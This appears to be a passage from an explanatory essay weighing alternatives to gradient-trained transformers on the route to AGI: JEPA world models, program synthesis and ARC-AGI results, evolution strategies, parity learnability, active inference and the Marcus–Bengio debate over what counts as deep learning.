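Other developers think a world model should generate what the world will look like. NVIDIA's Cosmos produces video, and computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, generates three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complains that "world model" now stands for whatever current AI lacks (reported in 蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). She adds that nobody knows exactly what such a model should represent.

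Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a version of Cosmos that they had trained further on robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC, and it never picked up and placed an object. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. This supports LeCun's efficiency argument, although Assran and colleagues were adapting a rival's model to a use that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried.

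Newer generative models still have trouble predicting what happens to objects. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives a model the start of a real robot recording and the robot's movements, then compares the model's video with what happened. In one case the gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and only 45.4 for the object it was handling. O'Shei blames training recordings in which most attempts succeed. If that is right, better data might help more than a new architecture.

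### OaK and Nested Learning

Sutton's proposal, OaK, is mainly about when a system learns and what it learns from. The name stands for "Options and Knowledge", where an option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until you reach a door. An OaK agent would notice features of its experience, such as a door being open, and set itself the task of bringing them about. It would learn an option for each task and a model of where that option leads, then use these models to plan. It would build new features from those that proved useful in planning, and all of this learning would continue for as long as the agent ran.

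OaK is still a design. When Sutton presented it in 2025, he said it depended on better methods for continual learning in deep networks. His start-up's work on continual learning still uses backpropagation.

Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, also tackles the complaint that a model's weights stay fixed after training. Some parts of its test model, Hope, update often as it reads, while others update rarely so they can retain older knowledge. Hope replaces attention with a memory that rewrites itself, but its other layers resemble a transformer's. It addresses Sutton's objection to frozen weights but not his objection to imitation, because it still learns from text by predicting the next token.

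LeCun's colleagues are also working on continual learning. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts while it plans, such as when an object is lighter than predicted.

### What the successors keep

| Successor | Left-to-right tokens | Transformer parts | Text data | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
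| V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel | no, but frame by frame | yes | no | yes |
| Energy-based models in general | not required | optional | optional | usually |
| Cosmos (diffusion version) | no | yes | yes, as captions | yes |
| OaK | no | not specified | not required | yes, with additions |
| Hope (Nested Learning) | yes | some | yes | yes |

If a descendant of V-JEPA 2 became the first AGI, it would refute the claim that no gradient-trained network can reach AGI. If it were still a transformer, as V-JEPA 2 is, it would also refute the claim that no transformer can. It would be consistent with LeCun's narrower claim that language models cannot reach AGI, but it would not prove that claim, since a language model might do so later. The case for his claim would be strongest if language models had stalled despite similar investment. People who cite LeCun but consider all neural networks a dead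 end would still have been wrong.

LeCun could reply that the training objective matters more than the method of adjusting the weights. The same method, gradient descent, was used to train AlphaGo to play Go, GPT-2 to write text and V-JEPA 2 to interpret video. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle also supports him, because reversing the training target was enough to make it easy. It is therefore reasonable to call JEPA a new paradigm, though one within deep learning. Much of the existing equipment and expertise would carry over, so a large AI company could adopt JEPA much faster than a method without neural networks.

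The reply does not help Marcus or Chollet, who object to what gradient-trained networks learn with any training objective. A model that can no longer push a block after the background changes colour is a good example of the problem they describe. If larger JEPA models are just as brittle, LeCun's alternative will be evidence for their criticism.

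## Can program search or probabilistic programs replace trained networks?

Chollet and Marcus think that a general intelligence needs explicit rules or programs as well as network weights. A rule can cover cases that look nothing like the examples it came from. For example, a person who works out that a puzzle's rule is "mirror the picture" can apply it to a picture of any size, while a network fitted to the same examples may reproduce them perfectly but fail on a larger picture.

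### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with hand-written rules or huge amounts of training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

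Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it sees while learning. Generalisation difficulty increases as the test differs more from the examples. By this measure, a person who picks up a game in ten minutes is more intelligent than a program that needs a million rounds to play it equally well.

Marcus's argument goes back to experiments from the 1990s. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It learned to copy new even numbers but failed on odd ones, because the correct last digit had always been 0 in training. People given such examples usually infer the rule "copy the input". Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, which are placeholders that let a rule apply to any value.

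His network had separate weights for each digit. A network that applies the same weights to every digit would learn to copy the last one from training on the others, so this failure doesn't extend to all gradient-trained networks.

### Searching for a program

Program synthesis looks for a rule by trying out programs. In this small puzzle, R is a red square, B is a blue one, a dot is an empty one, and a slash separates the two rows:

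| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · / · · | · B / · · |
| Example 2 | R · / R · | · B / · B |

Suppose the search has four primitives, or basic operations: flip the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, turn it a quarter clockwise, and change red to blue. No single operation solves the first example, but four of the 16 two-step programs do. These combine the colour change with either the left-right flip or the quarter turn, in either order. The second example rules out the quarter turn, which would put both blue squares in the top row, so two examples are enough to find the rule.

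The difficulty is that k primitives make kⁿ programs of n steps:

| Steps | Programs from 4 primitives | Programs from 100 primitives | Time to test the latter at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10 billion | under 3 hours |
| 10 | about a million | 10<sup>20</sup> | about 3 million years |

A neural network could make the search much smaller by narrowing the choice at each step. If it picked out three likely primitives each time, there would be only 59,049 programs of ten steps, which would take 0.06 seconds to test. The search would fail if the right primitive was missing from the three at any step. Chollet wants to use deep learning to guide program search in this way.

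AlexNot, the synthesiser without a neural network, uses hand-written pattern detectors and costs $0.000035 per puzzle. Alone, it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. When Case and Danger combined it with a neural system that had won an earlier contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. The puzzles also suit a symbolic program unusually well, because each square already has a definite position and colour. With a photograph, something would first have to find the objects, which neural networks are good at.

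### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, learns its own primitives and its own guide. It alternates between three activities:

- It searches for programs that solve a set of problems, trying the ones its neural network considers likely first.
- It looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds them to its library as new primitives.
- It trains the network on solved problems and on "dreams", problems it makes up by running random programs from the library.

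In the grid puzzle, for example, DreamCoder might find that many solutions flip the grid and then recolour it, and make this pair of steps a fifth primitive. A six-step program that uses the pair three times would then be three steps long. The search would have to consider 125 three-step programs instead of 4,096 six-step programs.

DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers this way. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search from the original primitives would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find the same program. DreamCoder took less than ten minutes once it had built up its library. But people still chose the original primitives and the practice problems, and gradient descent trained the guide. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, Chaudhuri describes this approach as a combination of symbolic search and gradient-based optimisation.

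### Learning a character from one example

A probabilistic program makes some of its choices at random, so each run can generate different data. Inference works backwards from the data to the choices that probably produced them.

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used this idea to learn handwritten characters from a single example. Their model describes a character as a small program for drawing it. It chooses a number of strokes, builds each stroke from simpler movements, and decides where each one starts or joins another. Further random choices vary the drawing a little each time, as handwriting does. To interpret an image, the model applies Bayes' rule:

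$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{program}) \times P(\text{program})$$

A program could draw a plus sign, for instance, as two strokes that cross or as four short strokes that meet in the middle. Both programs draw the image equally well. If two crossing strokes are 50 times as common in other alphabets, then the first program is 50 times as probable. The first program also predicts that if the vertical line slants in another person's plus sign, its upper and lower halves will slant together.

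Lake and colleagues tested the model on alphabets it had not seen. Given one image of a new character, it had to find another drawing of the same character among 20 candidates.

| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic program | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, designed for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

This was good evidence that programs can learn from fewer examples than the networks of 2015. But the model also had more information than the networks, which were trained only on pixels. Its designers built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes, and they trained it on recordings of pen movements in 30 other alphabets.

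The 2015 model's lead on this test didn't last. In 2017, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% for a neural network that compared images through a series of glimpses. It used only pixels but trained on more alphabets than the 2015 model. In a 2019 review, Lake and colleagues objected that most researchers had used easier versions of the test and had neglected its other parts, such as drawing new examples and inventing new characters. In 2023, however, Lake and Marco Baroni showed that an ordinary transformer, after training on many small invented languages, could combine newly learned words about as systematically as people. This weakens the claim that such generalisation needs built-in symbols.

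### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles along with his definition of intelligence. In each puzzle, the solver sees two to six pairs of grids, works out the rule they share, and applies it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, and the rules use only basic ideas such as movement and counting. He designed them this way to stop developers from getting a high score simply by adding training data.

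Program search at first did better than neural networks on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* reports that brute-force search over hand-written operations dominated the 2020 contest. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024, according to Chollet's announcement, reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

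The leading contest entries of 2024 rotated and recoloured each puzzle's examples to make more of them, then adjusted a neural network's weights on these before answering. Gradient descent can therefore learn something useful from a handful of examples. CompressARC is an even clearer case, because it trains a small network, with no pretraining, on the single puzzle it has to solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the contests, reports that CompressARC solves 20% to 34% of version 1 and about 4% of version 2.

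ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 and was harder. Its designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle they included. In April, o3 scored below 3%, which the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called "clear evidence" that leading models were far from human-level general intelligence. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It was a neural system that trained on artificial puzzles and then adapted to each test puzzle.

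Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so commercial models usually score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on version 2 by July 2026. The contest entries caught up in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. It attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation to each test, so the result favours neither approach alone. A network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, also scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch.

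### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of the ARC-AGI benchmark made up of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn what each action does, and then plan. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

Among the first models tested on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and in September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

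Those last two figures come from different set-ups, as Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. Sol used ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's 99.9% came from OpenAI's adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for Astra:

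| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the fair comparison is 7.8% against 62.7%. An estimate on the published scorecard, quoted by intenex on Hacker News, puts Sol's score at about 30% with a harness like the one Astra used. Either way, the improvement in under two months was very large. Constantin's title overstates the harness's contribution, because the adapter helps a model remember what it has worked out but doesn't supply the rules of the games or a symbolic solver.

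Memory still makes a big difference to newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter in November but 70.3% without one, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

Astra was also efficient, which matters more under Chollet's definition than the score alone. At its maximum setting in the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But the number of actions measures only experience within the game, while Chollet's formula also includes what a player knows beforehand. Astra brings a vast amount of training to each game and people bring years of life, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

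### Symbols that a network writes

Astra's notes on the games looked like a small programming language. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize separately let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added others for combat and moving guards, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. He also wrote that the key question is how robust this ability is, and that success on the test does not prove AGI. ARC Prize agrees that it is not proof, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of real life.

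Astra's notes are evidence for Marcus's view if he means that an intelligent system has to use symbols, but evidence against it if he means that engineers have to add a separate symbolic component, because Astra wrote the notes itself. Raschka stresses that Astra is still a reasoning model, so its success refutes the claim that no gradient-trained network can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves.

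### Chollet's response and Ndea

After Astra's release, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). This concession is about speed, so he can still believe that program synthesis would be a better route.

In 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", and *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October. Part of his complaint was that language models drew attention and talent away from other ideas. A strong language model doesn't directly refute this, because the complaint is about where researchers put their effort. But it would be hard to maintain if language models reached AGI before anyone made the alternatives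 work.

Chollet and Mike Knoop, his co-founder at ARC Prize, started the laboratory Ndea in January 2025 to pursue one of those alternatives. In its founding statement, Ndea called deep learning and program synthesis "equally important" and compared the state of program synthesis with that of deep learning in about 2012. By April 2026, Ndea was quoting a more radical description of its work, as an attempt to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself" through a method called symbolic descent.

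Envisioning's glossary entry *Symbolic descent* describes a search for the shortest programs that capture the structure of the data. A program can't change by a tiny amount the way a weight can, so the method needs new search algorithms in place of ordinary gradient descent. If symbolic descent works without a neural guide, it will be a successor that doesn't use gradient training, unlike the hybrid Ndea first proposed. Ndea also produces *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast in which researchers discuss their papers on program synthesis, but the podcast doesn't test symbolic descent. The case for the method still rests on the general argument for programs.

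### When a language model proposes the programs

Language models have become very good at generating plausible programs, the step that made program search so computationally demanding. The POPL tutorial announcement *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026) says they have "fundamentally remodeled the landscape" of the field. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and used the puzzle's examples to select among them. This solved about half of a set of public puzzles, whereas GPT-4o scored only 5% on the hidden puzzles when it answered directly.

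Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to open problems. A user supplies a starting program and code that scores any attempt. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and suggest changes. The software runs and scores the new versions, then keeps promising ones for the next round. Unlike methods that evolve a network's weights, AlphaEvolve evolves the text of a program.

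AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The evolutionary search and the language model both contributed, since results got worse on both problems the developers tested when they removed the search or used only a smaller model.

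The systems in this table all search for programs, but they differ in where the candidates come from:

| System | Source of candidate programs | Gradient-trained part |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 ARC contest | hand-written operations | none |
| AlexNot | evolutionary search with hand-written detectors | none |
| DreamCoder | a learned library | a small network that guides the search |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's suggestions | a large language model |

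AlphaEvolve's success refutes the claim that gradient-trained networks, or language models in particular, cannot help discover new algorithms. It is also good evidence for the hybrids that Marcus and Chollet recommend. It doesn't show that networks are insufficient alone, because a reasoning model can propose and reject candidates in its own chain of thought, and a stronger one might not need the outer search. It also doesn't favour transformers or left-to-right generation over the alternatives, since a diffusion model that wrote equally good code could replace Gemini.

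The method also needs a way to score programs automatically. This is easy for matrix multiplication but hard for a legal argument or a novel, where there is no reliable way to choose which candidates to keep. Replacing the language model with hand-written operations would not remove this limit, because purely symbolic search needs such a score too.

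## Can a system learn without gradients?

Critics of gradient-trained networks can point to a mathematical result about gradient descent. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes an easily stated kind of pattern that gradient descent almost never learns, whatever network it trains.

### A pattern that gradients miss

A parity is a rule that labels a row of n bits "odd" or "even", depending on how many ones are in a secret set of positions. If these are positions 1 and 3, then 110 is odd and 101 is even. The learner sees labelled rows of random bits and has to label new ones.

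Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a small network that was wide enough to represent every parity. It did worse as the rows got longer, and at about 30 bits it was no better than guessing. It failed because a nearly correct answer scores no better than a random one. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all rows, so a guess with 29 of the 30 positions right still gets half the labels wrong.

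The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever parity is the target. For the 2ⁿ possible parities, the variance of the gradient from one target to another is at most

$$\text{Var} \leq \frac{G^2}{2^n}$$

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/32,768. One would have to average over about a billion examples to make the sampling noise that small. The bound holds for any differentiable architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

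This is a failure of learnability, and other methods can solve the problem easily. Each labelled row is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Eliminating one unknown at a time, as in school algebra, is usually enough to find the secret positions from slightly more than 30 rows.

The result is weaker evidence against gradient-trained networks than it may seem. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable time with small batches of examples and specially prepared starting weights. Small batches help because the gradients from individual examples contain information that averaging removes. Training on intermediate answers also helps. In a second experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the number of downward-sloping lines in a set of images was odd or even. Networks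 trained only on the final answer stopped making progress as the sets grew, while networks also trained on the slope of each line did much better with an eighth as many training steps. A language model that has learned to program can also write the elimination procedure and run it, even though gradient descent could not have found the parity directly.

### How evolution strategies work

An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, changes the weights of each copy slightly at random, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. With θ for the weights, ε for a random change, σ for its size, F for the score, N for the number of copies and α for the step size, the update is

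$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

This needs no backpropagation, because the software only has to run the network and score it. But the average update is still a gradient. When σ is small, the score of a copy is roughly F(θ) + σ(g · ε), where g is the gradient of the score. Multiply this by ε/σ and average over many random changes. The first term vanishes because the changes average to zero, and the second becomes g because the components of ε are independent and have a variance of one. For larger changes, the exact result is

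$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed score, averaged over nearby weights.

The one-weight network from the start illustrates this. Its input is 2, its weight is 1 and the right answer is 6, so the slope of its squared error is −16. One could instead estimate the slope by trying weights of 0.9 and 1.1, which give squared errors of 17.64 and 14.44. The error falls by 3.2 as the weight rises by 0.2, which again gives a slope of −16.

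So "gradient-free", the usual description of these methods, means "without backpropagation". In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that the update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the random changes shrink fast enough.

Evolution strategies also have trouble with the parity problem. With squared error, the target affects a network's score only through the correlation between its output and the labels. For 30 bits, that correlation is typically about 1/32,768 of the output's size or less, so the scores contain almost no information about which parity is the target.

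They do help when a system has no usable gradient, for example because its weights are whole numbers or it contains ordinary code. Sarkar and colleagues suggest using them to train networks together with symbolic modules for memory or calculation, which would suit the hybrids Marcus wants.

Estimating the gradient from random directions is noisy. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that the squared error of the estimate is about d/N times the squared length of the true gradient, for d weights and N random directions. With a billion weights and a thousand directions, the error is about a thousand times as large as the true gradient.

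### Tuning existing language models

Researchers at OpenAI revived the method for deep learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017). With 1,440 parallel workers, they taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, an hour of training used about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C, a reinforcement learning method, and gave better results on 23 games and worse on 28. The networks were tiny by today's standards.

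*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to adjust every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with only 30 copies per step. The main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, on every model tested.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley then got different results with the same code for evolution strategies but a different version of GRPO (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026). The table compares the two studies on the models both tested, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO settings.

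| Model and study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better in the Berkeley study than in the one by Qiu and colleagues, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the advantage they found. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two models, usually by a few points.

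It is still surprising that 30 copies are enough to tune billions of weights, since the noise should swamp the signal. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that only a few directions matter much when developers tune a pretrained model. Most of the noise would then have little effect on the new task, but it could still damage other skills. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. As training with evolution strategies continued, accuracy on an unrelated test also fell by about 10% from its peak, while it stayed stable with GRPO. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants models to keep learning after release, as Sutton does.

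Other researchers have tuned larger models. Kaya and Hashemi tuned models with up to 14 billion weights. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, used a close relative of evolution strategies on models with up to 30 billion. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, reached 72 billion, but their method starts after a round of gradient-based tuning and adjusts only a small set of numbers, about 2,000 to 4,000 in models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

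### Training from scratch

All these language models had first learned from text by backpropagation. Training one from scratch is much harder, because far more directions matter.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolution instead of gradients to train a small recurrent network with six layers and weights that were all 8-bit whole numbers. With 1,048,576 copies of the network per step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width reached a higher loss, 3.58, when they trained it by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But the evolved network needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and they trained the transformer with a plain form of gradient descent instead of the improved versions that developers normally use.

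Training a model by comparing copies of it, instead of computing gradients, fails when there are few copies. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 355 million weights by comparing two copies at each step. The loss got stuck near 8.5, which means the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Backpropagation brought the loss below 3, a probability better than 1 in 20.

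### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, suggests a larger departure. The agent keeps a probabilistic model of its world and updates it after each observation, using Bayes' rule or an approximation. Surprise is calculated like the penalty in next-token prediction, so it is high when the model assigned the observation a low probability.

The agent also acts to reduce the surprise and uncertainty it expects in future. The theory treats the outcomes an agent prefers as the ones it expects, so missing a reward counts as a surprise. In simplified form, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

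$$\text{expected reward} + \text{expected information gain}$$

The second term makes it worth opening an unfamiliar door just to see what is behind it.

VERSES, a company that develops this approach, tested it in *AXIOM* (2025). Its agent has no neural network and learns without gradients. It groups the pixels of a game into objects, sorts the objects into types, and describes their movement with simple patterns such as falling or bouncing. It then learns when an object switches from one pattern to another, such as when a ball hits a paddle. If nothing in the model explains a new observation, the agent adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job.

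The researchers built ten simple games and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn each one. They compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents that need relatively little experience, BBF and DreamerV3. AXIOM had the highest average score on six games, tied for the highest on two and came last on two. These are some of the total rewards:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
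| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM's score dipped and then recovered.

These are impressive results for so little experience, but the games suit AXIOM. They consist of single-coloured shapes that move along smooth paths, and AXIOM's designers built in the assumption that the world is made of such objects. The researchers say these hand-made assumptions are the main limitation, and they leave Atari and Minecraft for future work. When given more than 10,000 steps, the deep-learning agents also improved on the games they had failed.

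It is also unclear whether active inference is responsible for AXIOM's results. AXIOM's average score was higher on eight of the ten games without the information-gain term, although most of the differences were small. The assumptions about objects probably helped more than the search for information.

### Local learning rules

Other researchers keep neural networks but object to backpropagation. To update a weight in an early layer, backpropagation needs information from every later layer. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this, and this dependence also prevents the layers from learning in parallel. A local learning rule instead updates each weight using only nearby signals.

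In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors, then changes each weight according to the errors next to it. *μPC* (2025) reports training 128-layer networks this way, but only on small images of handwritten digits and clothes. *Error Highways* (2026) finds that predictive coding has still not scaled reliably, partly because layers far from the source of an error receive almost no signal.

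Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on "bad" data, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the bad data. As *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains, this amounts to training a series of shallow networks instead of one deep one.

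Hinton tested forward-forward on networks with no more than four hidden layers. *The Price of Locality* (2026), which examines why the method does worse than backpropagation, extends the tests to image networks of up to 108 layers and language models trained on up to 2.48 billion tokens. The diffusion model LLaDA was trained on about a thousand times as much text.

### Neural networks without backpropagation

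The widest of the four levels, gradient-trained networks, therefore covers two separate things a sceptic might doubt, neural networks and training by backpropagation. NEAT's evolved networks were an early sign of this distinction. The table's last column gives the largest scale reached in the studies above.

| Method | Neural network | Backpropagation | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies and close relatives, tuning | yes | only in earlier training | 30 billion weights, or 72 billion with only a small set of adjustable numbers |
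| Evolution strategies, from scratch | yes | no | a six-layer language model |
| Predictive coding | yes | no | 128 layers, on small images |
| Forward-forward | yes | no | language models trained on 2.48 billion tokens |
| Active inference (AXIOM) | no | no | ten simple games, 1.6 million parameters |

A critic of backpropagation can therefore keep neural networks and train them with an evolution strategy or a local rule. Gradient descent also works without neural networks, for example to fit the parameters in an equation for a planet's orbit, so a critic of neural networks can still use it. If the first AGI were a neural network trained from scratch by an evolution strategy, it would refute the claim that neural networks can't reach AGI, but not the claim that backpropagation can't produce it.

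Evolution strategies offer less to sceptics who, like Sutton, object to the solutions that gradients lead to, because these methods follow an estimate of the same gradient. Their smoothing favours weights whose neighbours also score well, but this makes little difference when the random changes to the weights are small. AXIOM and program search are more radical alternatives because they can learn without following a gradient.

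## In which public debates did the two sides mean different things?

Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio debated the best way forward for AI in Montreal on 23 December 2019. A year later, in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus described the question as whether "big data and deep learning alone" are enough to reach AGI. According to Smith's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods. They differed over terminology and history.

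### What counts as deep learning

Marcus had existing techniques in mind. His Nautilus article *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) describes deep learning as a statistical technique in which simplified "neurons" approximate the patterns in large data sets. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published earlier that year, raises ten concerns about deep learning and argues that AGI would need other techniques as well.

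Bengio had a research programme in mind and did not defend the networks of the day. In *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning* (2019), the slides for an October lecture, he wrote that their mistakes reveal an understanding that is "very shallow and superficial", but he expected new kinds of deep network to provide the remedy. In the abstract of his talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), he conceded that past progress was mostly in intuitive tasks such as perception, and proposed new architectures for conscious ones such as reasoning. LeCun had used a similarly wide definition in a 2018 argument with Marcus, covered in TNW's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*, where he described deep learning as the gradient-based learning of non-linear functions.

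The answer to the debate's question therefore depends on the definition:

| Is deep learning alone enough? | Marcus | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| If it means the networks and training methods of 2019 | no | no |
| If it means any network that descends from them | probably not | probably |

Bengio and Marcus disagreed only in the second row of the table, but much of their later argument was about which row their disagreement belonged in. The organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five posts that they exchanged between 26 December and 1 January. Marcus titled his first "The Deep Learning Pivot" and his second "A research program is not a set of techniques".

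Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said deep learning's only commitment was to be "neurologically based". He had a point about this wide definition, because it would count almost any successful system inspired by the brain as a success for deep learning and make the claim that deep learning is enough very hard to refute. But Bengio was already using the wide definition in his talk twelve days before the debate, so it is fairer to say that the two men started with different definitions than that Bengio switched to escape defeat.

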